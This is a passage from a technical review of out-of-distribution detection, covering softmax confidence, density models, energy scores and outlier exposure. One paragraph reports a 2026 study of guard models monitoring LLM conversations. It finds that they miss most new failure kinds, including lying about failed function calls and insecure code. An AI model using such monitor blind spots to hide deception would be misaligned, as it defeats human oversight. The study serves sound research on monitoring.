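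Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training task so that the constant prediction leads to a safe action. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, but the comparison is unfair because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

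### Do more accurate classifiers detect new classes better?

If confidence depends on class-separating features, a network that learns better features should also be better at rejecting new classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Open-Set Recognition* by training networks on some classes and using others as unfamiliar inputs. Across three training methods and the standard small benchmarks, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for rejecting the new ones correlated at 0.95.

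Some of that correlation comes from pooling the datasets, since handwritten digits are easy by both measures. On ImageNet, where Vaze and colleagues compared different architectures on the same classes, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes closely related to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

The stronger evidence comes from improving the training. Vaze and colleagues kept the same small architecture but trained it longer, with better data augmentation and label smoothing. The AUROC of softmax confidence rose from a previously reported 0.577 to 0.827 on TinyImageNet, where the network learns 20 classes and has to reject 180 others. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.677 to 0.901, and scoring by the largest logit instead gave 0.936. Much of the apparent weakness of softmax confidence in earlier comparisons therefore came from poorly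 trained baselines.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link by arguing that more accurate models should be better calibrated, and so less confident on new classes. This is the weakest part of their case, because a model can be well calibrated on familiar data and still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Better features seem a more likely explanation.

Even a highly accurate classifier makes many mistakes when the new classes are similar to the old ones. Vaze and colleagues built a standardised benchmark with easy and hard sets of new classes, and tested a ResNet-50 on it, using the largest logit as the score.

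| Known classes | Accuracy | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 86.2% | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 0.787 | 0.728 |

The bird classifier was right 86% of the time on known species, but ranked a hard unknown bird above a known one in about a fifth of pairs.

Li and colleagues later extended the comparison to 54 ImageNet models. The relationship between accuracy and AUROC was nearly linear for weaker models, but above roughly 75% accuracy, results on new classes varied more and depended on the pre-training data. Some of the best models had seen the supposedly new classes during pre-training, and their AUROC jumped with almost no change in accuracy. Vaze and colleagues had noticed the same problem with a vision transformer. For such models, a high AUROC may reflect prior exposure to the test classes rather than an ability to recognise something new.

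### Confident failures in recent work

Two studies from 2026 examine what could supplement softmax confidence when a classifier is confidently wrong. Both mainly concern mistakes on known classes, so they are only indirectly relevant to new classes.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that softmax confidence reduces the whole feature vector to one number. In a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes to the features affect confidence along one direction and have almost no effect along the other 767. This is true of any smooth single-number score, so it suggests adding a second score but doesn't show that confidence depends on the wrong direction. Their second score removes the main directions of variation from the feature vector and measures how far the remainder is from training examples of the predicted class. Combining this distance with softmax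 confidence matched or improved the ranking of correct over wrong predictions in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shifted test set.

Confidence already contained most of the useful information, and the gains were largest where it was a poor guide. Of two versions of the same transformer, the one with worse confidence scores gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC and the other gained 0.08.

Another way to find mistakes is to alter the image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tried this with six mild changes, including rotation, blur and noise. On clean images, consistency was worse than softmax confidence at finding mistakes in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much compute.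 Kalita and Singh prove that a prediction can flip only if the alteration moves the logits far enough to close the gap between the top two. The original output already contains that gap, so a flip adds little information on clean images.

Consistency helped when the softmax confidence itself was corrupted, as it was on images attacked with tiny, deliberate pixel changes. Consistency separated these images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence, which tended to be higher on the attacked images. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it, but far fewer attacks then succeed.

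Similar problems arise for guard models, which are classifiers that flag harmful or misaligned behaviour in a language model's conversations. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from it, such as jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy and lying about failed function calls. With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard model caught 90.8% of familiar failures but on average only 38.8% of the new kinds. Adding two OOD scores, one for how unpredictable the text was and one for how far the model's internal activations were from those on safe training conversations, raised the average for new kinds to 45.7%. Neither score is a softmax confidence. The combination still caught less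 than 3% of insecure code and of both kinds of deception about function calls, and it flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. With the activation score alone, the Swahili rate was 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the data used to fit that score cut the rate to 7.6% without lowering the share of new failures caught.

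## Would modelling the density of the inputs solve the problem?

Softmax confidence estimates how probable a class is, assuming the input belongs to one of the known classes. One way to check this assumption is to train a second model that estimates the density $p(x)$ and to reject low-density inputs. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, and better generative models of images later made it seem practical. It can fail badly on photographs, because some of these models give images of house numbers a far higher density than the photographs they were trained on.

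### Higher density for house numbers

A normalizing flow is a network that turns a picture $x$ into an equally long list of numbers $z$, using only invertible steps. Training makes the lists for the training pictures look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of a picture then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

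The last term accounts for stretching. If the network stretches the region around $x$ to three times its volume, the density at $x$ is three times the Gaussian density at $z$. Papers in this field call $p(x)$ the likelihood of the picture.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on two datasets and tested it on others. They measured bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher density.

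| Training set | Test pictures | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. This makes the density of a typical SVHN picture roughly $10^{994}$ times higher. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on this pair. A detector that treated higher density as a sign of an unfamiliar input would score 0.936.

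Nalisnick and colleagues found the same result in two other kinds of generative model and in flows trained on faces or ImageNet and tested on SVHN. Averaging five flows didn't help, and stopping early wouldn't either, because SVHN had the higher density throughout training. Pictures of a single flat colour got the highest densities. The effect doesn't occur in reverse, since a flow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 pictures a lower density than house numbers.

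### Pixel statistics and architecture

Even the true density of familiar inputs can be higher, on average, at OOD inputs than at familiar ones. Suppose both kinds of input come from normal distributions with mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs and 0.5 for OOD inputs. The OOD inputs cluster around 0, where the familiar density is highest, so scoring inputs by that density detects OOD inputs with an AUROC of only 0.30, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

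SVHN has a similar relationship to CIFAR-10. The average pixel values are close, but SVHN's vary less in all three colour channels. If two datasets share a mean $x_0$ and have covariance matrices $\Sigma_q$ (OOD) and $\Sigma_p$ (familiar), the average log-density of the first exceeds that of the second by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_p)\right].$$

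Nalisnick and colleagues worked this out for flows that stretch space equally everywhere. The curvature is negative for these flows whatever their weights, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher density. They admit the approximation is crude, but it correctly predicted that making pictures greyer would raise their density.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined how flows work internally to explain this failure. Many flows have layers that hide some of the pixels and adjust them using the rest. If a layer predicts the hidden pixels well, it can subtract its prediction and stretch the small remainder, which raises the density. The usual mask is a checkerboard, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. A layer that has learned this from images of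 clothing can predict the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit equally well. Images of house numbers are especially easy to predict because they have large patches of nearly uniform colour.

Replacing the checkerboard with a mask over half the picture didn't remove the problem. The first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. Forcing the predictions through a narrow bottleneck helped, giving digits a lower density than clothing. On faces, the bottleneck improved the ranking, but SVHN images still had a slightly higher density than the faces.

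Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows on feature vectors from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. AUROC was close to 1 for flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers (SVHN), and 0.73 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 features and tested against SVHN. The feature vectors had 1,792 entries, so high dimension alone can't explain why flows trained on pixels fail.

Their results imply that architecture matters more than the training objective. They prove that for any bounded density there is another with the same values on every training picture and an arbitrarily high density on any finite set of other pictures. Both have the same likelihood on the training set, so maximum likelihood training can't distinguish them. As with cross-entropy, the loss doesn't determine the output on unfamiliar inputs.

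Newer generative models have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, that had been trained on ImageNet. Its loss detected plant and animal photographs fairly well but failed completely on close-up textures. The model could often restore noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

### Typical sets or estimation error?

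These experiments don't show whether the flows estimate the density wrongly or house numbers really lie where the density of CIFAR-10 is high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a region can have high density but almost no probability.

In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre and about $10^{657}$ times lower at a distance of 55. Nearly every sample still lies close to that distance, because there is far more volume there. The samples fall in what information theorists call the typical set, the points whose log-density is close to the average. Flows seem to behave similarly, since one trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images resembling house numbers, even though it assigns such images high density.

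Their remedy is to flag inputs whose log-density is unusual in either direction. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the score is

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training set. This caught several of the OOD datasets that had defeated a simple threshold, although results for the same pair of datasets varied greatly between models. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Density of States Estimation for Out of Distribution Detection*, extend the idea to several statistics at once, flagging inputs whose combination of values is rare among training pictures.

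In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the failures to estimation error instead. The typical-set account requires CIFAR-10's true distribution to have some density on images of house numbers, but they would not expect to draw such an image from it even with infinitely many samples. If they are right, the true density of those images is zero, and a perfect model would detect every one as out-of-distribution.

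They also show that a small error is enough. Suppose the true distribution contains a million equally likely pictures, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 other pictures. Each familiar picture then has probability $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, and each unfamiliar one has $1.00 \times 10^{-6}$. The model generates a familiar picture 99% of the time and its loss is only 0.01 above the minimum, but it ranks all 10,000 unfamiliar pictures above every familiar one. With only 100 unfamiliar pictures, moving slightly more than 0.01% of the probability is enough. House numbers could plausibly be such a small set, since there are far fewer smooth pictures than textured ones.

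The success of typicality tests is consistent with both accounts. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports good results with a generalised typicality test and concludes that failures of the simple threshold don't prove the model is miscalibrated. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a test for abnormal densities will flag house numbers even if the model is wrong to give them an abnormally high density.

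The choice of typical set is also somewhat arbitrary. Li and colleagues note that the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian looks very unusual if we measure its distance from the origin, but ordinary if we measure the average of its coordinates.

For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, estimation error seems the more likely explanation, and the experiments on flow layers suggest where the error comes from. But even a perfect density would not solve detection in general. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score, including one that uses the true density, there is some OOD distribution that it detects no better than chance. For example, reflecting every point from a two-dimensional Gaussian into the first or third quadrant changes the distribution but leaves each point's density under the original Gaussian the same.

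### A perfect density still depends on the coordinates

If the familiar inputs are squares whose side lengths are spread evenly between 1 and 3, the density of the side length is 0.5 throughout. The density of the area of the same squares is 0.25 divided by the side length, so it falls from 0.25 for the smallest squares to 0.083 for the largest. A density threshold of 0.1 would accept every square if we measured side length, but reject the largest if we measured area.

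Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, generalise this. An invertible change of coordinates $f$ divides the density at each point by the local change in volume,

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1},$$

but keeps all the information about the input. They prove that for nearly any ranking of inputs, some choice of coordinates makes the true density produce it. Another choice makes the density constant, so that neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can reject anything.

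Pixel values depend on the camera, its settings and how the image was resized. Although nobody chose these coordinates to defeat a detector, there is no particular reason why density measured in them should match what people consider unusual.

This argument assumes that the true density is above zero everywhere, because a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates. If house numbers have zero density under CIFAR-10, a perfect model would detect them whatever coordinates we use. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the pictures makes every density positive. It does, but in pixel coordinates a house number's density would still be far below that of a real CIFAR-10 picture. Adding noise therefore shows that the zero-density assumption is fragile, but it doesn't explain the observed ranking.

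### The debate in 2026

Recent papers still treat the cause as unsettled. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists typical sets, estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) surveys the many proposed corrections to likelihood and notes that nearly all reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers.

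Some current work builds on a formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. For a familiar distribution $P$, an OOD distribution $Q$ and a model $P_\theta$, the average log-density of familiar inputs exceeds that of OOD inputs by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

Entropy $H$ is higher for more varied data. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the model is perfect, so the second term is zero. The first term is 0.318 and the entropy difference is −0.693, so the total is −0.375. OOD inputs get the higher density because they are less varied.

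*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses this to correct the ranking. The method adds noise to each picture before the flow scores it, and adds more when the picture's features, taken from a pre-trained network, are less like those of the training set. This raises the entropy of OOD pictures most. The method worked about equally well when the flow received only the noise. In that version the flow does little more than measure how strong the noise is, so the detection must come from the pre-trained features.

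Density works better on tables of measurements than on images. Kim and colleagues compared a flow with 13 other detectors on 47 such tables, and the flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858 against 0.836 for the runner-up. Most of these datasets have fewer than 100 columns, and the columns are less correlated than neighbouring pixels. They found no cases of the ranking problem, but their definition depends on how other detectors perform. The flow scored below 0.5 on one dataset, which they didn't count because most of the other detectors did too.

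### Detection needs a ratio

The density $p(x)$ answers the question of how common an input is among familiar ones. A user wants to know whether the input is more likely to have come from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, the odds of that are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{familiar})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}.$$

The first factor is the same for every input, so the best possible ranking depends only on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$. Changing the coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. A low $p(x)$ is a reason to suspect that $x$ is OOD only if $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ is at least as high as $p(x)$.

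Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with familiar inputs and OOD inputs drawn from normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with variance 1. The ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, so the best detector flags large values of $x$. The table compares this detector with one that uses the true density and one that uses the density of a badly wrong model, whose mean is −10.

| $x$ | True density | Ratio | Wrong model's density |
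|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.002 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.14 | 8 × 10⁻²³ |
| 2 | 0.054 | 7.4 | 2 × 10⁻³² |

The true density gives −2 and 2 the same score, although the OOD source is about 3,000 times more likely to produce an input near 2 than near −2. The wrong model's density falls steadily as the input increases over this range, so it ranks the inputs almost perfectly.

The AUROC is the probability that a detector correctly ranks a randomly drawn familiar input $X$ and OOD input $Y$. The best detector ranks them correctly when $Y - X$ is positive, which happens with probability 0.921. The true density ranks them correctly when $Y$ is farther from zero than $X$, so $Y - X$ and $Y + X$ must have the same sign. The difference and the sum are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is $0.921^2 + 0.079^2 = 0.855$. The wrong model's AUROC is almost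 exactly 0.921, and Li and colleagues point out that the best mean for detection is minus infinity.

The wrong model detects OOD inputs better only because its error happens to be in the direction away from them. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2 instead, its AUROC would drop to about 0.08, while the true density's would still be 0.855. The example shows that a good fit to familiar data doesn't guarantee the best detection, and that doing better than the true density requires some knowledge of where OOD inputs lie.

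Several methods supply that knowledge by dividing $p(x)$ by a background density, which can come from a second model trained on perturbed pictures, a general image compressor, or a model of miscellaneous photographs. The gains can be large. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists an AUROC of 0.93 for one such ratio on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But every background density is a guess about how OOD inputs are distributed. Thresholding $p(x)$ alone also involves such a guess, because it is equivalent to using a uniform background in the chosen coordinates.

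### Gaussians over feature vectors

Instead of modelling pixels, we can model the feature vectors of a trained classifier. The best-known method comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). It fits one Gaussian per class, with a separate mean $\mu_c$ for each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them. The Mahalanobis score of an input with feature vector $\phi(x)$ is

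$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

A higher score means a more familiar input. Apart from constants, it is twice the log-density under the best-fitting class.

The inverse covariance scales distance relative to the usual spread. Suppose a class has its mean at the origin, with variance 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. Moving 2 units from the mean along the first feature gives a squared distance of 1, while the same move along the second gives 16. Differences therefore count most in directions where familiar pictures hardly vary.

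This is sensible only if OOD pictures differ in those directions. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, with pictures of new classes as OOD inputs. They gradually replaced the Gaussian mixture's fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. At each step, the mixture fitted the familiar data worse, but detection improved. The test covers only one network and one OOD dataset, but it shows that the conflict in the one-dimensional example can occur with real data.

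Keeping only the 32 to 256 directions that worked best for a given OOD dataset raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average over four networks, but choosing them required access to OOD pictures. For a vision transformer, directions that helped to detect new ImageNet classes worsened the detection of textures and wildlife photographs.

Feature densities can also capture irrelevant distinctions. In another example from Li and colleagues, the familiar data contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is on average 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that has learned the breeds accurately would rate an ordinary dog as far more suspicious than an ordinary cat.

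### Reading a density from the logits

A classifier's logits can also define a density without a second model. Take the joint density of input $x$ and class $k$ to be proportional to $e^{z_k(x)}$. Summing over the classes gives

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k e^{z_k(x)} = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},$$

where $E(x)$ is the energy. Dividing the joint density by $p(x)$ gives back the ordinary softmax. The constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to one, and although it is practically impossible to compute, it is the same for every input and so doesn't affect the ranking.

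Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the energy of an already trained classifier as an OOD score. They compare it with softmax confidence through the identity

$$\log(\text{softmax confidence}) = \max_k z_k(x) + E(x).$$

For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the log of the softmax confidence is the top logit plus the energy, or 4 − 4.07 = −0.07. Familiar pictures tend to have a large top logit and a low energy, which partly cancel in softmax confidence. Energy alone retains the overall level of the logits. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, using energy instead of softmax confidence lowered the average FPR95 by 18 percentage points.

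The advantage is smaller on harder tests. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, Li and colleagues report that switching to energy lowered FPR95 from 66.2% to 59.4% on textures and from 70.3% to 68.4% on plants and animals. On new ImageNet classes, FPR95 rose slightly, from 77.4% to 77.8%.

Cross-entropy doesn't require the energy to follow the density, because adding the same amount to all of an input's logits leaves the loss unchanged. The energy may still follow the density because of how training changes the logits. If we could change the three logits directly and the picture showed a cat, a gradient step of size 1 would change them by about +0.064, −0.047 and −0.017. These changes sum to zero, but the energy depends mostly on the largest logit, so it falls by about 0.06. Training therefore tends to lower the energy of pictures that the network already classifies correctly. Nothing in the loss raises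 the energy of other pictures, and because the network uses the same weights for all pictures, the energy of unfamiliar ones may fall too.

### Training the logits as a density

Grathwohl and colleagues add the missing upward push. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, minimises the usual cross-entropy and also maximises $\log p(x)$ on the training pictures. The gradient of the second part with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

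$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = -\nabla_\theta E(x) + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x')\big].$$

The first term lowers the energy of the training picture. The second comes from $Z$ and raises the energy of pictures drawn from the model. If the model puts density where there is no data, its samples tend to land there and training raises the energy there. When the model's distribution matches the data, the two terms cancel on average. The samples are negatives in the energy-based sense of "contrastive", and they change as the model does, unlike a fixed set of noise or outlier images.

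Drawing the samples is the difficult part. JEM usually starts from a stored earlier sample and takes 20 small steps towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each. Every weight update therefore needs about 20 extra forward and backward passes through the network. With only 20 steps, the samples are approximate, which makes the gradient approximate too. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that training regularly diverged and that they had to restart it with a lower learning rate or more regularisation.

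The resulting network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of similar design. The table gives AUROC for three OOD datasets, with either the density or softmax confidence as the score.

| OOD pictures | Density, Glow | Density, JEM | Confidence, standard | Confidence, JEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
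| Faces | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

JEM's density no longer ranks house numbers (SVHN) above the training data, and it detected unfamiliar inputs better than Glow's on all three datasets. But JEM's softmax confidence did better still on all three, so most of the practical benefit didn't come from thresholding $p(x)$. Joint training made softmax confidence clearly better at detecting faces and slightly worse at detecting house numbers. It also reduced the calibration error on familiar data, from 22.3% to 4.9% on CIFAR-100.

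Later work has mostly tried to make training more stable and reduce the computation it needs. *JEM++* (Yang and Ji, 2021) limits how far each sampling step can move, starts new samples from a rough model of the training data instead of from noise, and skips some of the repeated computation. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) reduces the drop in accuracy by favouring weights for which small changes barely affect the loss. It also trains the density only on unaltered pictures, because cropped and shifted copies distort the distribution the model is supposed to learn.

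*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* traces the instability to poor samples, which make the upward and downward pushes on the energy unequal. Balancing them made it possible to train a joint model to classify speech sounds, which ordinary JEM training had failed to do.

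## What does training against outliers and noise change?

Cross-entropy gives no weight to inputs that never occur in the training data. One remedy is to add such inputs, called negatives, during training and teach the network to be unsure about them or reject them. JEM draws its negatives from the model itself, but most methods use noise, generated pictures or photographs from elsewhere. This training often works very well on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the negatives. It helps much less with near-OOD pictures, and it usually leaves ReLU networks confident very far from the data.

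### Learning a density ratio from noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed fitting a statistical model by training a classifier to tell the observed data from artificial noise. Suppose the noise has a known density $n(x)$ and there are $\nu$ noise samples for every data point. A discriminator outputs $D(x)$, the probability that $x$ is data. Its expected cross-entropy is proportional to

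$$-\int \big[p(x)\log D(x) + \nu\, n(x)\log(1-D(x))\big]\,dx.$$

The discriminator can take a different value at each $x$, so we can minimise the integrand point by point. Setting its derivative to zero gives $p(x)/D(x) = \nu\,n(x)/(1-D(x))$, and therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+\nu\, n(x)}, \qquad \frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{\nu\, n(x)}.$$

The best discriminator's odds equal $p(x)/n(x)$ up to the factor $\nu$, so we can recover $p(x)$ because we know $n(x)$. In the two-Gaussian example, suppose there are equal amounts of data and noise, and the noise is spread evenly over $[-100, 100]$, so its density is 0.005. At $x = 0.5$ the best output is 0.98, so the odds are about 48, and 48 × 0.005 gives the true density of 0.24.

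Noise-contrastive estimation writes the discriminator's log-odds in terms of the model's log-density, so training the discriminator fits the model. Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that the estimated parameters converge to the true ones, and that the method works even if the model's density doesn't integrate to one. Doubling the model's density everywhere would double the discriminator's odds, so more noise would be classified as data and the loss would rise. The normalizing constant $Z$, which is the reason JEM has to draw samples from the model, can therefore be fitted as another parameter.

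The noise also gives the loss some weight in regions with practically no data. At $x = 10$, almost all the training samples are noise, so the discriminator has to output a value near zero. It can hardly learn whether the true density there is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-19}$, because both give an output of almost zero, but rejecting the input doesn't require distinguishing them.

What the discriminator learns depends on the noise it is trained against. With uniform noise, the best discriminator ranks inputs in the same order as the density does. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why density works so poorly on images, because a network can learn to tell photographs of animals from random pixels without learning anything about photographs of other things.

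### Adding an "unknown" hypothesis

We can use the same calculation to give the two-Gaussian classifier a third possible answer. Suppose that 99% of inputs come from A or B, and 1% come from an unknown source spread evenly over $[-100, 100]$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid x) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.005}{0.01 \times 0.005 + 0.99\,p(x)}.$$

| $x$ | $P(\text{unknown} \mid x)$ | $P(B \mid x, \text{known class})$ | $P(B \mid x)$ |
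|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.4999 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.99995 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.999999998 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 150 | 0 | 1 − 10⁻¹³⁰ | 1 − 10⁻¹³⁰ |

The classifier still gives B a high probability at 3 but rejects 10, although B's lead over A is much larger at 10. The unknown source becomes the more likely explanation beyond about 5.1. This threshold doesn't depend much on the prior, since making the unknown source a hundred times rarer moves it only to about 6.1.

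The range of the unknown source matters much more. An input at 150 is outside that range, so the unknown source can't have produced it, and the correct posterior again puts nearly all the probability on B. Adding an unknown source as a hypothesis fixes overconfidence only where we assumed unfamiliar inputs could occur.

### Outlier exposure

Image classifiers can't use this formula directly, because neither density is known. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead train on a large auxiliary set of outliers. The classifier keeps its $K$ classes, and an extra loss term rewards it for giving each class a probability of $1/K$ on the outliers:

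$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log q_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \log q_k(x)\Big].$$

To find the ideal output, collect everything the loss contains about one input $x$:

$$-\sum_k \Big[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Big]\log q_k(x).$$

The probabilities $q_k$ must sum to one, and under that constraint the expression is smallest when each $q_k$ is proportional to its bracket. Dividing by the sum of the brackets gives

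$$q^*_k(x) = w(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \frac{1-w(x)}{K}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

The ideal output mixes the true label probabilities with the uniform distribution. The weight on the true label probabilities, $w(x)$, is the output of the best discriminator between familiar pictures and outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the same result. If $\lambda$ is 1/99 in the two-Gaussian example, $w(x)$ equals one minus the unknown probability in the table, so the ideal output for B is 0.785 at $x = 5$ and 0.5 at $x = 10$.

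After outlier exposure, low softmax confidence can therefore indicate an unfamiliar input, even without a "none of these" class. But confidence is also 0.5 at $x = 0$, where the data is dense and the classes overlap, so it still doesn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers for their CIFAR classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. They used ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000 for the scene classifier and Wikipedia sentences for the text classifiers. The test sets came from other sources. The table gives the average AUROC of softmax confidence before and after brief fine-tuning.

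| Training data | Ordinary | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Photographs of scenes | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

The training outliers don't have to look like the unfamiliar test inputs. When a house-number classifier was trained with web photographs as outliers, its AUROC for detecting emojis and other icons rose from 0.964 to 0.998.

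The variety of the outliers matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 pictures from Tiny Images worked almost as well as a larger sample. Using 50,000 far less varied pictures from CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

Training against outliers can also correct a density model. PixelCNN++, which estimates an image's density one pixel at a time, failed to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers much as Glow did, with an AUROC of 0.158. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with a loss that pushes the log-density of outliers below that of familiar images by a set margin. AUROC rose to 0.758 on house numbers and from 0.524 to 0.685 on CIFAR-100, as we would expect if detection needs a density ratio.

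### What an extra class has in common with outlier exposure

A more obvious way to use outliers is to add a "none of these" class and label them with it. The ideal network then gives each known class a probability of $w(x)\,p(k \mid x)$ and the extra class $1-w(x)$, which is the calculation in the two-Gaussian table. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the two approaches estimate the same quantities, the discriminator's output and the label probabilities, and differ only in how they combine them into a score:

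- One minus the extra class's probability is $w(x)$ alone.
- The largest probability among the known classes is $w(x)\max_k p(k \mid x)$.
- The confidence under outlier exposure is $w(x)\max_k p(k \mid x) + (1-w(x))/K$.

A related method fine-tunes the energy to be low on familiar pictures and high on outliers. Its ideal ranking is provably the same as that of $w(x)$.

The choice matters in their example of a classifier that sorts one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of each coin has a national design, but the other is the same everywhere, so the correct prediction for the common side is uniform across countries. If the outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the classifier to make a uniform prediction for them too, and confidence can't separate a chip from a coin showing its common side. An extra class for outliers can separate them, because a poker chip is clearly not a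 coin.
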